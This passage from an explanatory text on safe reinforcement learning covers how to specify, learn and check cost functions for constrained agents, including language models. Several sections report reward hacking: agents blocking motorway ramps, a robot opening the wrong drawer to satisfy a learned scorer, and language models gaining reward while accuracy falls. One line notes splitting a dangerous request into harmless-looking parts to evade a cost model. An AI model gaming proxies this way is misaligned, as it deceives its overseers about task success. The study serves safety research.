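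The system judged 98% of test pairs correctly and detected 98% of violations, but about 19% of the violations it reported were false alarms. These figures imply that about 8% of the pairs were violations, so a system that never reported one would have been right about 92% of the time. Dong and colleagues split the pairs of runs and sentences at random, so the same sentence could appear in both training and testing. The accuracy therefore doesn't show how well the system handles new sentences.

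Agents trained with the true cost violated the constraints up to four times as often as agents trained with the predicted costs. The true cost was 0 until the violation ended the run, whereas the predicted cost gave the agent a signal earlier. When Dong and colleagues removed the network that assigns these earlier costs, the agents performed about as well as with the true cost. The gain came from better credit assignment, and the sentence contained no extra information about safety.

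A program wrote the training sentences by examining random runs and describing them with templates, so someone had already written code to recognise each kind of event. Such a system saves work if it can apply what it has learned to new rules or places. In a test with a different arrangement of hazards, agents trained with its costs avoided violations about as well as those trained with the true cost.

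### Asking a language model to write the cost

A language model can also write a cost function as ordinary code, which the designer can read and test. *E2CFD* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives the model a description of the task, the safety requirement and the original reward and cost functions. The model writes several candidate cost functions, and the designers add some rough ones. After a syntax check and a human review, the system trains an agent briefly with each candidate. It scores the agents with a function that the language model also wrote, combines the candidates in proportion to their scores, and asks the model to improve on the result.

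They tested this on one navigation task with hazards in fixed positions, using three training seeds.

| Method | Runs that reached the goal | Runs that entered a hazard | Training time relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a safety cost | 100% | 22.0% | 1.00 |
| Generated cost, best version for safety | 100% | 0.0% | 1.60 |
| Generated cost, fastest version | 100% | 2.3% | 1.08 |

The comparison with constrained algorithms is harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues allowed those algorithms an expected cost of 10. An algorithm that used its allowance was doing what the designer asked, even if the generated cost led to fewer violations. In a separate test with a limit of zero, Wang and colleagues' method also came closest to avoiding all violations. But it adds the generated cost to the reward as a penalty, so the designer has no budget to set, and the size of the penalty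 again determines how much harm the agent accepts. The language model also started from an existing cost function, so the experiment shows that it can improve a cost, but not that it can write one for harm that nobody has yet coded.

More recent work still leaves the choice of inputs to the designer. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) prompts a language model to write a function that takes one observation and returns 0 if it is safe and 1 if it isn't. The paper also instructs the model to be slightly conservative and count some near misses as unsafe.

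No function of a single observation can express the residents' rule if the observation contains only the vehicle's position and speed. Even if the language model interprets "three laps in a row" correctly, such a function has nowhere to store the count. The designer could instead ask for two functions, one that updates a memory after each pass and one that computes the cost from it. For the residents' rule, both would be only a few lines long, and the designer could test them on FFSFFSFFSF and FFFSSSSSSS before training.

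### Comparisons of whole responses

When the agent is a language model, it is difficult to write a formula for harm, but people can often say which of two answers is more harmful. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked people to compare answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on the harmlessness comparisons, then used a Lagrange multiplier to balance reward and cost.

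For a request $x$ and two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, the cost model $C$ predicts the comparison as

$$P(y_1 \text{ is more harmful than } y_2) = \sigma\bigl(C(x,y_1) - C(x,y_2)\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Adding the same constant to both costs changes nothing, so comparisons alone cannot show where acceptable answers end. Dai and colleagues therefore also asked whether each answer was harmful, and trained the model to give harmful answers a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost. Zero then has a meaning, and the designer can use it as the budget.

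The constraint still limits the average cost, so very harmless answers can offset a very harmful one. If 99 answers each have a cost of $-1$ and one has a cost of 50, the average is $-0.49$ and the constraint holds. Setting negative costs to zero would prevent this, but the budget would then have to be slightly above zero to allow for errors in the cost model.

The cost model scores the whole answer at once, so nobody has to divide the cost among the words. The score can reflect earlier messages only if they are part of the model's input. For example, someone could ask for dangerous instructions in five parts, each of which looks harmless. A cost model given only the latest request and answer would miss this, but one given the whole conversation might detect it.

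More recent work also describes the language model's task as a CMDP. In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025), the state is all the text so far and each action adds one token (a word or part of a word). The paper argues that human language already reflects constraints on what is safe and ethical to say, and that a language model should respect them as well as maximise a reward. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer constraints, written as sentences, from text demonstrations and interaction with an environment. The paper reports that, in a text-based navigation environment, this method led to fewer high-risk decisions than standard training on human feedback when conditions changed. It presents the experiment as a proof of concept, and the environment is much simpler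 than an office where an agent sends emails and deletes files.

### What a full text history leaves out

A language model that reads all its previous text needs no counter to follow a rule such as "do not give the customer's address in this conversation more than once", because that text shows whether it has already given the address.

An agent with tools also changes things outside the text. Suppose it deletes a folder and receives the reply "done". Its history does not show whether the folder was the only copy. Two runs could have identical text up to that point even though one was harmless and the other disastrous, just as two fast passes could look identical to a vehicle with no information about the market. A cost that depends only on the text would be the same for both runs.

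The agent may be able to find out before it acts, for example by checking whether a backup exists. Like the camera in the market example, this check causes no harm and is useful even with a budget of zero. But someone has to provide the tool, and the agent needs a reason to use it. If the cost depends only on the recorded text, deleting the folder has the same cost whether or not a backup exists, so the agent gains nothing by checking. A cost that depends on the true outcome, at least during training in a simulator, gives the agent a reason to check.

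On long tasks, the history may exceed the amount of text a model can read at once, so the software around the model may drop the oldest part or replace it with a summary. The agent then chooses its actions based on a shortened history $m_t = f(h_t)$. If two histories have the same $m_t$ but different actions are safe after each, the agent's state description is again incomplete.

How much dropping older text matters depends on the rule. An agent can obey the rule about three successive splashes by looking at only the last two laps, but to obey "at most four splashes per run" it needs a count from the whole run. Summaries can also lose necessary details. If an agent may email at most three customers a day and the summary records only that it "contacted several customers", it cannot tell whether it may email another. The shortened text may even leave out the rule itself.

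A cost model that reads the full record would assign the right cost to the fourth email, but the agent's text would still not show that it was the fourth. The same problem arises when the counter is hidden from the vehicle. It is safer for the email tool to keep the count and add it, along with the limit, to the agent's text at every step. The designer then needs to decide which counts matter before the software starts discarding text.

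## Checking the specification before and after deployment

An agent that stays within its budget has only satisfied the cost constraint as written or learned. The measured total excludes any harm that the cost omits, such as hitting the vase in Safety Gym's easier tasks. To check for such harms, the designer needs people's judgements or a criterion that played no part in training.

| When | Check | Sign of failure |
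|---|---|---|
| Before training | Compare labelled runs | People accept one run and reject another, but both cost about the same |
| Before training | Score the starting policy's runs | Some kind of harmful run scores better than the runs it could replace |
| After training | Have people judge the policy's own runs | They reject runs that are within the budget |
| After training | Test in new conditions | Violations appear that were absent in training |
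| After deployment | Trace each complaint to a recorded run | The run had a low cost |

### Runs with the same cost and different labels

The designer can ask the residents to label a few dozen recorded runs. The designer can then sort the runs by cost and look for adjacent runs with different labels. If two such runs also have equal visit counts, like the alternating run and the one with fast passes on laps 1 to 5, no change to the numbers can separate them, but a change might if their counts differ.

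A learned score can do well on average and still fail this check. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a model that scores camera images of each attempt. In a random pair of one success and one failure by the starting policy, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, barely above chance. Only about 17% of the failures were of this kind, so they lowered the average only from about 91% to 85%: $0.17 \times 0.54 + 0.83 \times 0.91 \approx 0.85$.

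Training against Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. A designer who tracked only the success rate would have seen the improvement and missed the added failures. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged. On a real robot arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of attempts with the starting policy to 24.2% after training against Robometer.

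The starting policy's scores explain why. Wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.61 and successes 0.64, but the average over all attempts was 0.32 because most failures made little progress. Suppose training maximises the expected score $G$, with a penalty of weight $\beta$ for moving away from the starting policy. When the penalty is strong, the frequency $p_j$ of outcome $j$ changes according to

$$\frac{\partial \log p_j}{\partial(1/\beta)} = \mathbb{E}[G \mid j] - \mathbb{E}[G].$$

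An outcome with an above-average score therefore becomes more frequent, even if successes score higher still.

The same formula applies to a CMDP with a fixed multiplier if $G$ is the return minus $\lambda$ times the total cost. A harmful kind of run becomes more common if its extra reward exceeds $\lambda$ times its extra cost. If the delivery vehicle can save time by driving over the pavement and the cost does not include this, the behaviour becomes more common at any value of $\lambda$.

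To apply the check, a person labels the starting policy's runs by outcome and compares the average scores. Luo and colleagues needed 120 to 512 runs for this, while training once took 5,040. The check's prediction was right in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. In a block-stacking task, the check flagged one of three arrangements. Training then raised the share of wrong-block stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and reduced it to zero in the other two. But someone has to think of the harmful outcome first, and training can produce behaviour that the starting policy never showed.

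### Judging the trained policy's own runs

People label the runs available at the time, and training then changes the policy so that it produces different ones. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars share the road with human drivers. In ordinary traffic, journeys take less time when the average speed is higher. When the automated cars were trained to maximise average speed, they blocked the motorway entrances, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

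The table gives the true reward in this simulator and two others. Higher (less negative) values are better. The stand-in reward leaves out political costs in the pandemic simulator and gives more weight to the price of insulin than to the patient's health in the glucose simulator.

| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
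| Trained on the stand-in | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Same, but kept close to the starting policy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Keeping the policy close to its starting point helped in all three cases, but Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to determine which strength of restriction worked best. A designer would need a withheld criterion to make that choice.

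They also prove a bound that shows why distance matters. Let $k > 0$ be the correlation between the learned and true costs of the starting policy's steps. Rewritten for costs, the bound is

$$\frac{\Delta c}{\sigma_c} \le \frac{1}{k}\left(\frac{\Delta\hat c}{\sigma_{\hat c}} + \sqrt{(1-k^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Here $\Delta c$ and $\Delta \hat c$ are the changes in the average true and learned cost per step, and each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that cost under the starting policy. The term $\chi^2$ measures how much the new policy's division of time among state-action pairs differs from the starting policy's. Suppose $k = 0.95$ and the average learned cost has not changed. If the new policy uses only pairs that took up half of the starting policy's time, in the same relative proportions, then $\chi^2 = 1$ and the average true cost can rise by at most 0.33 standard deviations. If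 those pairs took up only 1% of that time, then $\chi^2 = 99$ and the limit is 3.3 standard deviations. If the new policy uses any pair that the starting policy never used, the bound puts no limit on the rise.

Language models show the same pattern. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model's reward rose during training on legal reasoning while its accuracy on 320 withheld questions fell by 43 percentage points. Its answers also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a run on medical questions in which a withheld score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training score kept rising to 72%. A designer who checked a withheld score at intervals would have known to stop near step 240. The final test would then need fresh questions, because the designer would have used the old ones to choose the stopping point.

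This decline is not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score that is wrong by the same constant everywhere still ranks all outputs correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring output does no harm. But a constant error does matter when a total cost is compared with a budget. If a learned cost is 0.1 too low on each of the vehicle's ten passes, the total is 1 too low, and a budget of 4 allows a true cost of 5.

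The evidence for learned costs is more limited but supports the same conclusion. In experiments by Low and colleagues, a simple baseline that learned both a cost and a budget ended with an average true cost of 284.2 on Hopper and 99.7 on HalfCheetah, against a limit of 25. The results varied widely between training seeds. Their method, TraCeS, retrains its model on new labels as the policy changes. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining reward models on new human feedback slows this kind of decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

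The test runs should also cover conditions that training did not. For the delivery vehicle, these might include a different street or a week of heavy rain. Kwon, Lamp and Feng trained insulin controllers with eight safe learning algorithms (*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Controllers that met their constraints in training often broke safety requirements when tested on simulated patients who were not in the training set. A filter that predicted the effect of each dose and blocked unsafe doses increased the time patients spent in the healthy glucose range by 13% to 14% for strong algorithms.

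### How many runs are enough

If a policy breaks the rule in a fraction $p$ of runs, the probability of seeing no violation in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.01$, this probability first falls below 5% at $n = 299$. Supporting a violation rate below 1% at 95% confidence therefore requires 299 runs without a violation.

| Rate to rule out | Runs needed with no violation |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
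| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

One violation raises the number of runs required for the 1% rate from 299 to 473. If observers notice only 80% of violations, they need 373 runs in which they notice none.

A policy can fail this test and still be good enough. A policy with a true violation rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a violation. Repeated testing makes it more likely that an inadequate policy will pass. If a designer tests five versions that each have a violation rate of 1%, there is a 22% chance that at least one passes.

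The runs must also be independent and resemble those in deployment. Ten laps on one rainy morning are not independent, because they share the same conditions. Cho and colleagues tested each policy on 1,000 runs with varied start or goal positions, and counted a run as a violation if any step broke the true rule. Finding no violations in 1,000 runs would support a violation rate below 0.3%, but only for the kinds of positions they sampled.

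For cases where running the new policy is too dangerous or expensive, Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, estimate its performance from runs of another policy, giving more weight to runs that the new policy would be more likely to produce. The method needs records of similar behaviour. If the old policy chose the vehicle's speed by a fair coin flip on each lap, only one ten-lap run in 1,024 would match FFSFFSFFSF (F for fast, S for slow). People also need to label the old runs, because an estimate based on the wrong cost would repeat the errors in that cost.

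### Why half the alarms can be false

The designer could save people time by having a classifier screen the runs. Suppose 2% of runs are unsafe and the classifier is right 98% of the time on both safe and unsafe runs. The table shows the expected results for 10,000 runs.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs | 196 | 4 |
| Safe runs | 196 | 9,604 |

Half of the alarms are false, and this share grows as the policy improves. If only 0.2% of runs are unsafe, 91% of the alarms are false. The number of alarms is also a poor measure of the violation rate, because this classifier would flag 2% of runs even if the policy were perfectly safe. If the classifier were actually right on 99% of safe runs, about 1% of runs would have to be unsafe to produce the same number of alarms. An error of one percentage point in the classifier's measured accuracy on safe runs could therefore hide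 the entire violation rate that the designer wants to rule out.

Some false alarms come from how people labeled the data. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives examples of harmless answers that a cost model trained on comparisons rated as unsafe. It argues that training on a comparison between two harmless answers forces the model to give one a higher cost.

The four missed runs are more dangerous than the false alarms, which waste time. Training a policy against the classifier's score can make such misses more common, just as training against Robometer increased wrong-drawer failures. SafeSAC-H's safety models, for example, were 97% to 99% accurate on runs of an unconstrained agent, but that doesn't show how accurate they are on runs of an agent trained to satisfy them. People should therefore review a random sample of unflagged runs as well as the alarms, and any classifier used for the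 final check should not have been used to train the policy.

### Deciding what to change

Some harms will appear only after deployment. According to Klassen, McIlraith and Muise's *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022), one reason is that a model may have no variable for a side effect, so even a person who foresees it can't directly tell the system to avoid it. They suggest monitoring side effects while a plan runs, and note that people who choose between several proposed plans can sometimes avoid harm that the model cannot represent. Oregon State University's *Negative Side Effects* is a repository of side effects found in deployed AI systems, with the setting, date and location of each. A designer could search it for harms from similar systems.

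When a complaint arrives, the designer can compare the harmful run with acceptable ones.

| What the comparison shows | What to change |
|---|---|
| The harmful run costs more than acceptable runs but is within the budget | A cost value or the budget |
| An acceptable run has the same visit counts, and someone can state what makes the difference | Add a state variable |
| The record contains the difference, but nobody can state the rule | Collect labels |
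| An acceptable run has an identical record | Add a sensor or change the environment |
| The agent cannot do its task without causing the harm | Change the environment |

Changing a number is the quickest option, so designers may be tempted to do it even when the problem is an incomplete state description. If the residents complain about three successive splashes, a tighter budget on fast passes would make such sequences rarer, but the vehicle would collect far less reward than it could if the state included a counter for successive splashes.

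### Changing the street instead of the vehicle

Saisubramanian and colleagues note that any update to a deployed agent's reward requires extensive testing for new risks. Their alternative, environment shaping, leaves the agent's model as it is. The agent plans its task and shows a person some sample runs. If the side effects exceed what the person will tolerate, the person picks the modification $\omega$ with the greatest net benefit:

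$$U(\omega) = N(\pi, E) - N(\pi, E_\omega) - C(\omega)$$

Here $N(\pi, E)$ is the penalty for side effects when policy $\pi$ runs in environment $E$, $E_\omega$ is the modified environment, and $C(\omega)$ is the cost of the change. The agent then plans again, because its old policy may no longer be best. If the agent can't complete its task within the permitted loss of reward, the person undoes the change and tries another.

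They tested this in two simulations. In the first, a robot pushed a box across a room with a rug and a vase, and the person could choose from 24 changes, such as covering the rug with a protective sheet. Five or fewer sample runs were enough to find a change that prevented the side effects without altering the robot's behaviour. Considering only three varied changes worked about as well as considering all 24, and halved the number of changes the robot had to try.

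In the second, a car drove over potholes, and the person could fill them or lower the speed limit. The car could give up 25% of its original performance. After ten sample runs, the method eliminated the side effects when it considered every change, but only reduced them when it considered four changes.

An agent that learned from feedback did not solve the problem in either simulation. This comparison favoured shaping, because the agent's state left out the features that caused the harm, and the robot with the box was allowed no loss of performance. The experiments also assumed that someone had already listed the possible changes and their costs, and that the person could carry them out.

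Filling the puddle would let the delivery vehicle drive fast on every lap and earn 10, without a counter or any labels. But Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that a permanent change can create new side effects or interfere with other agents. A smoother road might encourage other drivers to speed, so the designer should watch the street again afterwards.

### Harm that cannot be allowed to happen once

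Revising the specification as complaints arrive helps when nobody can list every harm beforehand. Saisubramanian and colleagues consider it practically impossible to identify all side effects at design time, because side effects depend on where the agent operates and what its users tolerate. However, they limit their methods to harms that are undesirable but not catastrophic.

One objection to relying on reports is that someone has to be harmed before the designer learns anything. If residents report one splash in ten, the first report will come, on average, at the tenth splash. More harm will occur while the fault is being corrected. If 200 vehicles each make one run a day and 1% of runs are harmful, there will be about 14 more harmful runs during a repair that takes a week. People may accept this when the harm is wet clothes, but not when it is a collision with a child.

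Testing cannot provide enough evidence about very rare disasters. Showing with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below one in a million runs would take about three million runs without a violation. Simulated runs are easier to collect, but they cannot reveal dangers that the simulator leaves out.

The objection seems right for irreversible harm, so the designer should restrict the agent from the first day, even where this reduces its reward. A mechanical speed limiter reduces the damage from collisions that nobody foresaw, and a trial with two vehicles exposes fewer people than one with 200. Near misses can reveal some faults before anyone is hurt, if the vehicle records them. If a serious fault appears, the designer should take the vehicles off the road while testing the new specification. Saisubramanian and colleagues likewise consider rewriting a deployed agent's reward better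 suited to safety-critical harm, where suspending the system is justified.
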